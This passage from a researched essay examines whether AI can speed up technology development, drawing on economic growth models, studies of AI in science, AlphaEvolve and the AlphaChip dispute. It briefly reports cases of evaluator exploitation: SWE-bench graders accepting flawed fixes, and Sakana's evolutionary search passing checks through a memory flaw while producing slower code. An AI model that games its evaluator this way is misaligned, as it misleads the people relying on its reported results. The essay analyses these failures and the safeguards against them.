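Hassabis accepts that no practical system can be the best at every task, but he expects most natural systems to be learnable. Things like cells, mountains and orbits have kept a stable form over time, which suggests a pattern behind them. A newly invented alloy has no such history, though it obeys the same physics as older ones. Whether most technologies share enough structure for one kind of AI to cover them is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

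### Skills that nobody has recorded

A newer argument applies the same concern about data to AI that does a researcher's whole job. Some forecasters expect that once AI can do AI research, it will soon master every other field without leaving the data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it won't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The argument has five steps:

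1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. An AI can't reliably score a task that it doesn't yet understand, and some data come into being only when real customers, voters or opponents react.
5. The data will therefore arrive only as people use AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

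For the second step, Reed distinguishes writing about a task from a record of somebody doing it. For most jobs, the internet offers descriptions, commentary and advice. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself. Reed admits that the claim about what data AI companies hold is partly a guess.

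Programming also gives an example for the fourth step. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that used such scores to improve itself could keep scoring higher without becoming much more useful.

One objection to this view is that general models carry skills from one field to another. Mathematics, programming and the ability to read a technical paper are useful in almost every field, and an engineer who changes industries can still use some of what they know. Reed answers that if training on some tasks carried over well to others, AI companies would have shown it by now. Instead, they buy practice exercises for their models one at a time. According to Mechanize, which makes such exercises, one engineer spends about a week on an exercise that fixes a single observed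 failure.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company would buy the exercises even if skills carried over fairly well, just as employers train capable graduates. The uneven abilities of current models are better evidence for Reed. In the 2026 interview, Hassabis complained that systems able to solve Mathematical Olympiad problems could still fail at elementary mathematics when somebody reworded the question, though models have improved since. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, also trace the unevenness to missing training data, but they think models lack data about mental functions that are hard to infer from behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking. They propose collecting it from brains. If they are right, AI could lose some of this unevenness without being put to work in every industry.

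General skill mostly helps a model make good proposals in new fields. A model trained on the battery literature can suggest a sensible new additive even if it was never trained to design batteries. But nobody knows whether the battery will last 15 years, and Reed is right that general skill can't replace a missing measurement.

But Reed's examples make the gap look wider than it is for most technologies. They include running a large company, becoming president and choosing the drone that would help Ukraine most, all of which depend on how other people respond. Much of a turbine blade's behaviour, by contrast, follows from known equations, and engineers can pay for tests to learn the rest. Reed accepts that current AI could help people design better drones faster, but he doubts that it could do the whole job without advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash. His argument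 is therefore a weak objection to AI as a design tool, and a stronger one to the prediction that AI researchers will invent everything else on their own.

### Firms in fields that were ready for AI

If the second camp is right, firms should gain more from AI in fields that suit it. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022.

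Zeng and colleagues scored each technical field by how often its patents also carried an AI classification code. The top tenth of fields scored 1, the bottom tenth scored 0.1, and fields with no overlap scored 0. A firm's "AI readiness" is the average score of its patents. For example, a firm with one patent in a field that scores 0.8, six in a field at 0.5 and three in a field at 0.6 has a readiness of 0.56. They then built an index of each firm's own AI capability from its annual reports, assets and job advertisements, and compared both measures with the firm's productivity a year later.

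Capability and readiness did work better together. For revenue per employee, the main estimate is:

*effect of one more point of AI capability = −0.0297 + 0.0272 × readiness*

At a readiness of 0, an extra point of capability was associated with about 3% less revenue per employee. At a readiness of 1, the loss was about a quarter of 1%. Zeng and colleagues describe the overall effect in very ready fields as positive, but by these figures it is roughly zero. When they used local government support for AI to separate cause from effect, the benefit of readiness and the loss at a readiness of 0 were both more than ten times as large, and the overall effect at full readiness was still slightly negative.

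Firms benefited when the field around them took up AI, but there was no clear benefit when they moved their own patents into fields that were more ready. A field's readiness can also change quickly. Machine-tool parts, for example, rose from the second-lowest tenth of fields to the highest in six years.

The result fits the second camp's view but is only a loose test of it. A field may score highly because it has good data and quick tests, or because AI was fashionable there. The capability index is also broad, counting servers, ordinary software and websites as AI assets. Revenue per employee can change for many reasons unrelated to whether a product got better.

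### Papers that cluster where the data are

Research papers show more directly where people use AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

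Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI merely attracted people who were already successful. But they don't claim to have proved that AI caused the difference.

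To measure the range of topics, they used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, found the centre of each group and measured the distance to its farthest member. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 sub-fields.

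Hao and colleagues also looked at why scientists use AI on some topics and not others. AI use was related to the availability of data, as the second camp would predict, and had almost nothing to do with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders.

It is easy to overstate how much AI has narrowed the range of topics that science studies. Hao and colleagues write that AI shrinks this range, but they compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are too few to have shrunk it by much across science as a whole. Papers that share any one technique would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a mixed sample. Nearly all the years in the data also predate large language models, which can work with material that earlier methods couldn't use.

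AI can also draw researchers towards neglected topics when it supplies the missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold's predictions became available, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one.

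## The view that better design is seldom the main constraint

A better design is useless until somebody has tested it, built it, won approval for it and persuaded people to adopt it. The third camp thinks these steps take up most of the time and money in developing a technology. Its members can accept that AI can find the better design. Amodei, an optimist, gives one of the most useful lists of the obstacles, and his guess that AI could speed up progress in biology tenfold already allows for them.

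### Amodei's five factors

Economists ask about the marginal return to labour or capital, meaning how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, and lists five factors that can make its marginal return small.

| Factor | Example | Possible way round it |
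|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before | Experiments on cells in place of live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | New measuring techniques in biology; almost none for chaotic systems |
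| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials, and habits that people won't change | Better-run trials, or science that makes some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

The fourth factor can hold back a technology that already works. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.

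Amodei expects the five factors to matter most at first. Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", and only physical laws hold absolutely. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

Most ways around the five factors are themselves technologies, so the same factors slow their development. A bigger accelerator, for example, takes years to build. A test on cells can replace an animal experiment only after researchers have shown that the two give the same results, so they have to run both for a while.

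Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that for most of these bottlenecks, nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed them up. That is probably true, but a workaround has to be found in time to matter. Amodei's tenfold guess assumes that the important workarounds will be found within a few years.

### Ten tasks and the weakest of them

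Weak links are essential tasks that cannot replace one another, so the worst-performed ones limit the overall result. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this idea in 1993. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle.

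The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have applied the idea to AI. The model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combines tasks by a formula that, when all tasks have equal weight, looks like this:

*Y = [(Y₁ʳ + Y₂ʳ + … + Yₙʳ) ÷ n]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

*Y* is total output, and *Y₁* to *Yₙ* are the outputs of the *n* tasks. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tasks are weak links when *σ* is below one. When *σ* is close to zero, total output roughly equals the output of the worst-performed task. When *σ* is one or more, perfecting a single task makes total output infinite.

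When the elasticity is 0.5, *r* equals −1, and the formula simplifies to the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/*Y* over all tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with an output of 1.

| Change | Calculation | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ÷ 10 | 1 |
| One task becomes ten times better | 10 ÷ 9.1 | 1.10 |
| One task becomes infinitely good | 10 ÷ 9 | 1.11 |
| Five tasks become infinitely good | 10 ÷ 5 | 2 |
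| Nine tasks become infinitely good | 10 ÷ 1 | 10 |

Once one task is ten times better, improving it further adds little, since even perfecting it would raise the gain in total output only from 10% to 11%. But perfecting a ninth task after the first eight doubles output, from 5 to 10 times its original level.

The same arithmetic applies to a project with ten equally long steps done in sequence. If design is one of the steps and AI does it ten times as fast, the project still takes 91% as long as before.

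The table leaves out one source of gains because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed, even though workers freed from the perfected tasks could move to them. If five tasks became infinitely good and their workers moved to the other five, doing them equally well, the output of each of those five would double and total output would be 4 instead of 2. In a real project, engineers who no longer have to draw up designs could run more tests, but they couldn't make concrete harden sooner.

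### How much depends on the elasticity

For a whole economy, Jones and Tonetti weight tasks by their share of total cost, *s*. If AI makes a group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes, then:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

They consider two cases, software and cognitive work. Software makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up about a third of GDP if it accounts for half of all pay.

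| Elasticity | Gain in GDP from perfect software | Gain from perfecting all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which gives a gain of a little under a fifth from perfecting all cognitive work. Conversable Economist reports that Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* puts the gain at a similar 19% if AI were to replace half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2.

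The case for a low number rests partly on many earlier estimates of how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit. One review put the average at 0.3, and more recent studies range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also cite the example of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other things, firms would have bought enough more of it to raise that share.

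This evidence is fairly convincing for past technologies, but it comes from a time when machines could do only some tasks. The elasticity may also change as a technology spreads. In the model of computer vision in *AI and Scale* (2026), the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and later falls below it. Training a vision system costs the same however much a firm uses it, so large firms benefit first. The model projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035.

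A technology can improve a lot and still have only a small effect on GDP. Computers improved enormously while US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist adds that longer healthy lives might matter more to people than any growth AI brings. The weak-links model is therefore stronger evidence about how much an improved technology changes the economy than about whether AI can improve the technology.

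### Growth in the simulations

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, new ideas make machines and workers more productive, machines take over more tasks, output rises, and people spend part of the extra output on finding more ideas. Each round speeds up the next, but the tasks that still need people slow the cycle down.

They fit the model to the American economy since 1950. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and on the tasks they did, their productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Similarly, a design tool that improves every year will probably bring shrinking benefits unless AI also takes on testing,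 building or some other step.

The version of 29 March 2026 has two main scenarios. In the first, automation continues as it has since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can grow infinitely fast, so growth would accelerate only until the model no longer applied.

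Jones's slides from May 2026 give higher figures, mostly for the fast scenario. The figure for the slow scenario is now 2.6% instead of 2.5%. In the fast scenario, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040.

These numbers are rough, because no statistical agency records which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The dates depend on these estimates, but the result that perfecting one task adds little does not.

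### AI as a normal technology

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that machines can't yet do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how slowly people and organisations change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change how people worked.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then use the products, for instance to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what the products make possible. Narayanan sees a big gap between the first two stages, so testing a model doesn't show whether a product built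 on it is useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restates the thesis as a "long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society. They think the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. They also think many of those limits should remain, whereas Amodei regards much of the bureaucracy around clinical trials as unnecessary delay. That disagreement is partly about values, because it depends on whether an approval step prevents enough harm to justify the wait.

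In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan go further in accepting rapid progress. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research. They still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

People leave plenty of working technology unused. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an older essay in The Gradient, gives the example of London Underground drivers, who earned almost twice the national median even though technology that could wholly or partly replace them had existed for decades. Even a perfect train design from AI would not have put that technology into use.

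The argument is weaker for technologies that don't need users to change their habits. A driver doesn't have to learn anything to benefit from a car body with less drag, and a builder can pour a faster-hardening concrete much like the old one. The factory or the building code still has to change, which is often slow too, but fewer people are involved.

Economy-wide figures don't yet show how much AI is contributing to productivity growth. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson puts growth in US output per hour worked at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted a decade, income per person would be about 7% higher than at the earlier rate. AI probably didn't start the acceleration, because investment in it was still small then, but it may be contributing now. Productivity growth has tended to increase more in industries that use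 more AI, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Syverson also warns that official statistics miss much of the value firms create when they retrain staff and reorganise around a new technology, so measured productivity can understate the benefits for more than a decade and later overstate them.

### What the replies dispute

People who agree about how quickly AI will improve can still expect very different economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of when they expected it to arrive.

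Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but questions five of the assumptions they use to extend it to the future. Coey was writing in March about an earlier draft of their paper, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, but the later version keeps those assumptions.

One assumption is that new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern. Coey instead expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because relieving them is profitable. The disagreement is over whether effort can relieve bottlenecks. It can relieve some of them. For example, a firm that is short of test equipment can buy more. But builders still wait 28 days for strength test results, even though they have long had good reason to want a faster test.

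Another is that research will work as it always has. The model's formula for new ideas is:

*new ideas per year = constant × R^λ × Q^φ*

*R* is spending on research and *Q* is the stock of existing ideas. Jones and Tonetti set *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same spending yields only a quarter as many new ones. Coey suspects that AI will raise both *λ* and *φ* by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, but admits that the evidence so far is anecdotal. A related objection is that the model does not separately account for AI research speeding itself up.

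Coey's last two objections concern labour. In the model, the number of workers grows by 1% a year, and they get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. But if AI can act as a digital worker, companies can add workers as fast as they can pay for computing. The model also assumes that people get no help from machines on the tasks they do, whereas AI might help them with tasks it can't do alone. An electrician with an AI assistant might rewire a house faster, for example. Both objections depend on how much of the remaining work AI can do or assist with from a computer, which is nearly all of it for software but much less for a bridge. Coey doesn't offer a rival model and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

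The blogger Bayesian Investor mainly disputes the speed of automation, and expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the change.

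If the robots arrive on time, the slow scenario is wrong. But Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That seems too strong, because Bayesian Investor expects other bottlenecks after 2030, such as energy supply, and a low elasticity would make those just as restrictive.

When applied to the development of particular technologies, the model leaves out time spent waiting, and neither reply addresses this. In the model, every task is work that a person or a machine can do. But when concrete has to cure or a battery has to age, replacing the person who waits with a robot saves no time. Robots could run thousands of such tests at once, which helps a great deal if the tests are independent but very little if each one depends on the last.

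### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI thinks GDP forecasts are a poor way to settle much of this question. Even if AI made the world economy a hundred times as large, no one could tell from that figure whether people had reached the stars or learned to build molecular machines. So in July 2026 it proposed estimating how long each technology would take to develop, one at a time, under stated assumptions about AI, such as that each AI can do any remote worker's job and needs one high-end chip to run.

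Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody knows what an AI far beyond human ability could do by considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people would at least know which extra ability the optimistic forecast depends on.

The answer can depend heavily on the estimate's assumptions about the physical world. Damon Binder's fast-doubling solar power system, for example, requires abundant robot labour. Without it, better solar designs wouldn't produce growth nearly that fast.

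A hypothetical ten-year battery project shows how such an estimate might work. It includes 24 months to design the battery, two 18-month rounds of ageing tests, 18 months to build a trial production line, 30 months to build a factory and 12 months of safety certification, one after another. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption about AI | Total time |
|---|---|
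| No AI | 10 years |
| It designs the battery instantly | 8 years |
| The design is good enough to need only one round of ageing tests | 6.5 years |
| Robots halve the time to build the trial line and the factory | 4.5 years |

Under the second assumption, AI saves almost as much time as under the first, although it doesn't make any single step faster. Better design can therefore save more time than engineers spend on design, because a poor design causes delays later. The third camp's argument is weakest where failed tests take up much of the schedule, as they do in drug development. In the battery project, a third of the remaining 4.5 years goes to a single ageing test, which engineers could replace with a quicker one only if they trusted it.

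## Does one method work across software, data centres and chips?

If AI can improve other technologies in general, it should do so most easily in software, data centres and computer chips, because a computer can score most designs in these fields without anyone building them, often in minutes. A method that failed in these fields would have little chance with technologies that are harder to test, such as batteries.

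The best-known candidate for a method that works across software, data centres and chips is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It searches for better computer programs. This makes it useful beyond software, because a program can also assign jobs to machines, describe a circuit or construct a mathematical object.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works rather like selective breeding:

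1. A person supplies a seed program and marks the parts that may change. The seed can be crude as long as it runs. The person also writes the evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent program from its store, adds a few other good programs as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A large language model proposes changes to the parent, usually by naming a block of code and writing its replacement. Google used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
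4. The evaluator runs the changed program. Easy tests come first, so a broken program fails before it uses much computing time.
5. The new program goes into the store with its scores. The store favours good programs but also keeps different kinds, so that the search doesn't settle too early on small variations of one idea.
6. The loop repeats, often thousands of times.

Here a learned model makes proposals and an ordinary program scores them, so a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to test. In the surrogate loop for designing parts, by contrast, a learned model did most of the scoring.

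Programmers have bred programs in this way for decades, but they had to write the rules for changing the code by hand. A language model has learned a great deal about programming in training, so more of its changes make sense. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, and it can change hundreds of lines of code rather than 10 to 20. Because it tests fewer candidates, it can use about 100 hours of computing on each one, while FunSearch's tests could take no more than 20 minutes on one processor.

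Google's data centres provide a good example of what comes out. Software called Borg assigns incoming jobs to machines. When a machine runs out of memory but still has processor cores free, no new job can use those cores, and engineers call them stranded. AlphaEvolve found this formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

*score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)*

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and two machines have room for it:

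| Machine | Free now | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| B | 2.5 cores, 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 0.5 cores, 32 GB |

Machine A gets the job and still has room for another of the same size. On machine B, the job would leave 32 GB of memory free but only half a core to use it. The last two terms of the formula penalise this kind of imbalance.

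Google developed the formula in a simulator of its data centres, tested it on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and then measured its effect across all its machines. The new formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity compared with the one it replaced. Few AI-designed improvements have been compared with such a strong baseline and tested so thoroughly in real use.

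### Why some gains are small and others large

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further results from inside and outside the company. The table combines some of these results with figures from Novikov and colleagues.

| Target technology | Performance measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Computing capacity recovered | Formula already in use | 0.7% of the total |
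| Matrix multiplication on Google's AI chips | Speed | Rules written by experts | 23% faster |
| Spanner, a Google database | Write amplification | Existing rules for merging stored data | 20% lower |
| Routing at FM Logistic | Routing efficiency | Heavily optimised earlier solutions | 10.4% better |
| Power-grid planning | Share of problems with a usable solution | Google's own neural network before the changes | From 14% to over 88% |
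| Circuits for a quantum computer | Error | Conventionally optimised circuits | One-tenth of the error |

The gains probably vary in large part because some existing solutions were already better than others. Google's engineers had a strong reason to tune the scheduling formula, since each 1% of wasted capacity costs the company a lot of money. In mathematics, where people have worked on some problems for decades, the gains are often tiny too. Since 1969, the best general method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices had needed 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that needs 48. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

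For the grid result, AlphaEvolve started from a much weaker baseline. Planners choose how much each power station generates so that supply meets demand without overloading a line. Google had trained a neural network to do this quickly, but 86% of its answers broke some limit and took a lot of work to repair. AlphaEvolve improved that network, but the comparison with the old version doesn't show that the new one beats the conventional software grid operators could use instead.

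How large a gain looks also depends on the measure. Suppose 5% of Google's capacity had been stranded. Recovering 0.7% of the total would then also be a 14% cut in stranded capacity. Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage divided by the amount it was asked to write. Cutting that ratio by 20% reduces wear and work on the storage devices, but it doesn't make the database 20% faster. If FM Logistic's 10.4% refers to distance, the reported saving of 15,000 kilometres a year implies that the original routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres.

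In one early result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). This added little to the finished product because, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, the standard design tools caught the same improvement at a later stage. Google DeepMind's 2026 list includes a more unusual circuit that went into a later TPU, but gives no figure for the gain.

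AlphaEvolve can also save engineers' time when the final gain is modest. Its faster matrix multiplication cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by only 1%, but the tuning took days, compared with "several months of dedicated engineering effort" according to Novikov and colleagues. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the comparison as weeks. The difference shows how loosely people measure the labour that AI replaces.

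The same loop therefore works on quite different problems, and Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, says the company now offers it to all its cloud customers. But each problem needs its own evaluator, and writing one can take most of the effort. Google set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used the system, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues also say that the need for an automatic evaluator "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope".

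It is hard to tell how often the method fails. The mathematical results include the problems on which AlphaEvolve found nothing new, but Google's lists of engineering results contain only successes.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve's results depend on more than its language model. They removed parts of the system and ran it again, a method called ablation. On two mathematical problems, each removal made the results worse. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

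Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, built an open system on the same principle. Their main test problem was to place 32 circles in a square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. They compared three versions:

- **No evolution:** the language model sees the same seed program every time and never learns how its earlier attempts scored.
- **Simple evolution:** good programs become the parents of new ones, but without the system's special ways of combining them.
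- **The full system:** the model also sees a parent's ancestors and other good programs, and a second prompt rewrites the instructions. Several separate populations develop side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs.

Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result. On the easier version with 26 circles, simple evolution caught up but needed more than twice as many tests.

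Assumpção and colleagues also tested two kinds of context, separately and together. The model never beat AlphaEvolve when it saw only a program's ancestors, but it did when it saw two or three other good programs instead, and seeing both improved the results further. Ideas from unrelated programs apparently help more than the current program's history. Keeping an archive of different kinds of programs also helped, which supports the reasoning behind AlphaEvolve's varied store.

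The full system's best sum of radii for 32 circles was 2.93956, about 0.06% higher than AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Each version ran only three times, and most of the detailed ablations used a single language model. These results are good evidence about how to make very small improvements on a packing problem, but weaker evidence about how to redesign a database.

A more expensive model wasn't always better. With a small open model, the system beat AlphaEvolve on the 26-circle problem after about 900 calls, which cost roughly $6. With Google's Gemini models it needed about 400 calls, but they cost $35. Gemini did better on five of the nine test problems and the small model on the other four.

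The system also had weaknesses. On one problem in mathematical analysis it scored at most 0.90, while AlphaEvolve reached 0.96. In a test of packing 5,000 items into bins, its rule wasted 0.2%, compared with 0.8% for a rule from an older system called EoH. With smaller bins, its rule wasted 3.2%, while the EoH rule still wasted 0.8%. This shows that a method can work on many problems and still produce solutions that work well only in some conditions.

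### When the evaluator is wrong

A search keeps the programs that score highest, even when the score comes from a mistake in the evaluator. Suppose a search tries 10,000 programs, and the best one whose speedup is real runs 1.3 times as fast as the original. One program in 5,000 triggers a timing error that makes it look 100 times as fast. The search has an 86% chance of producing at least one such program, which will then rank first. The search will also use it as a parent for new programs, so the error will spread to them.

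This happened to the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and an evolutionary search to write code for Nvidia's graphics chips, and the company announced that the code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common versions. Other programmers tested it and found that one supposedly very fast program was about three times slower than the original. The evaluator compared each program's output with a correct answer, but because of a flaw in how it handled memory, a program could pick up the correct answer left over from an earlier calculation and pass the check without doing the work. Sakana acknowledged the error and said it would revise its results.

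This problem is worse than a surrogate model's errors, which engineers can catch by running the best designs through the slow evaluator. If the evaluator itself is wrong, running it again repeats the mistake, so engineers need an independent check.

Google used several safeguards in its work on AlphaEvolve. For scheduling, the search could change only the ranking of machines that Borg, Google's job scheduler, had already judged suitable, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. For matrix multiplication, Google kept half of the examples out of the search and used them later as a test. When AlphaEvolve rewrote FlashAttention, code widely used in language models, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version, which was 32% faster, was correct for every possible input.

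Hidden tests are useful for hardware too. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports a start-up's claim about a processor that AI agents designed. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on only ten. This makes it harder to design a processor that performs well only on the programs used to tune it, though the other 15 still reflect what the start-up thought the chip should be good at.

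### The dispute over AlphaChip

The longest argument about whether AI has improved chip design concerns a Google system now called AlphaChip. It is used to choose where to put the macros, which are large blocks such as memories, on a chip that also contains a vast number of much smaller cells. Good positions keep the wires short, which saves power and lets signals arrive sooner.

In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described the system in *Nature*, in a paper titled *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional method then fits in the small cells. The network learns by trial and error to reduce an estimated cost:

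*cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density*

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and *λ* and *γ* set how much each counts. Google first trained the network on earlier chip blocks so that it would not have to learn each new one from scratch. The paper reported that within six hours the network produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all the main measures, and Google used it for a new generation of TPUs.

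Critics questioned the baselines. A group inside Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee wrote a paper in 2022 arguing that stronger conventional methods did better, but Google declined to publish it. In 2023 Andrew Kahng, who had written a favourable commentary on the original paper for *Nature*, and his group at the University of California, San Diego, published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The group rebuilt parts of the method that Google hadn't released and tested it on public chip designs. They compared the results with those of human experts, commercial software from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that moves components at random, accepting some bad moves early on and fewer later.

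In most of the group's tests, simulated annealing scored better than Google's method on Google's own formula. The Cadence software also generally produced better finished layouts. The group also found that Google's code started with component positions from another company's commercial design tool, and that its layouts got worse without them. The original paper had not made this clear.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells design software, went further in a 2024 critique in *Communications of the ACM*. He examined the paper's methods, combined the earlier re-tests, and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was slower. He also accused the paper of selective reporting.

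Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in November 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed*. They made four main objections to the San Diego tests:

- The group had not trained the network on earlier chips, although learning from experience was the point of the method.
- It had used half as many graphics processors and about one-twentieth as many of the programs that collect practice runs.
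- It had stopped training before the network finished improving.
- Its test designs used older manufacturing processes than Google's chips.

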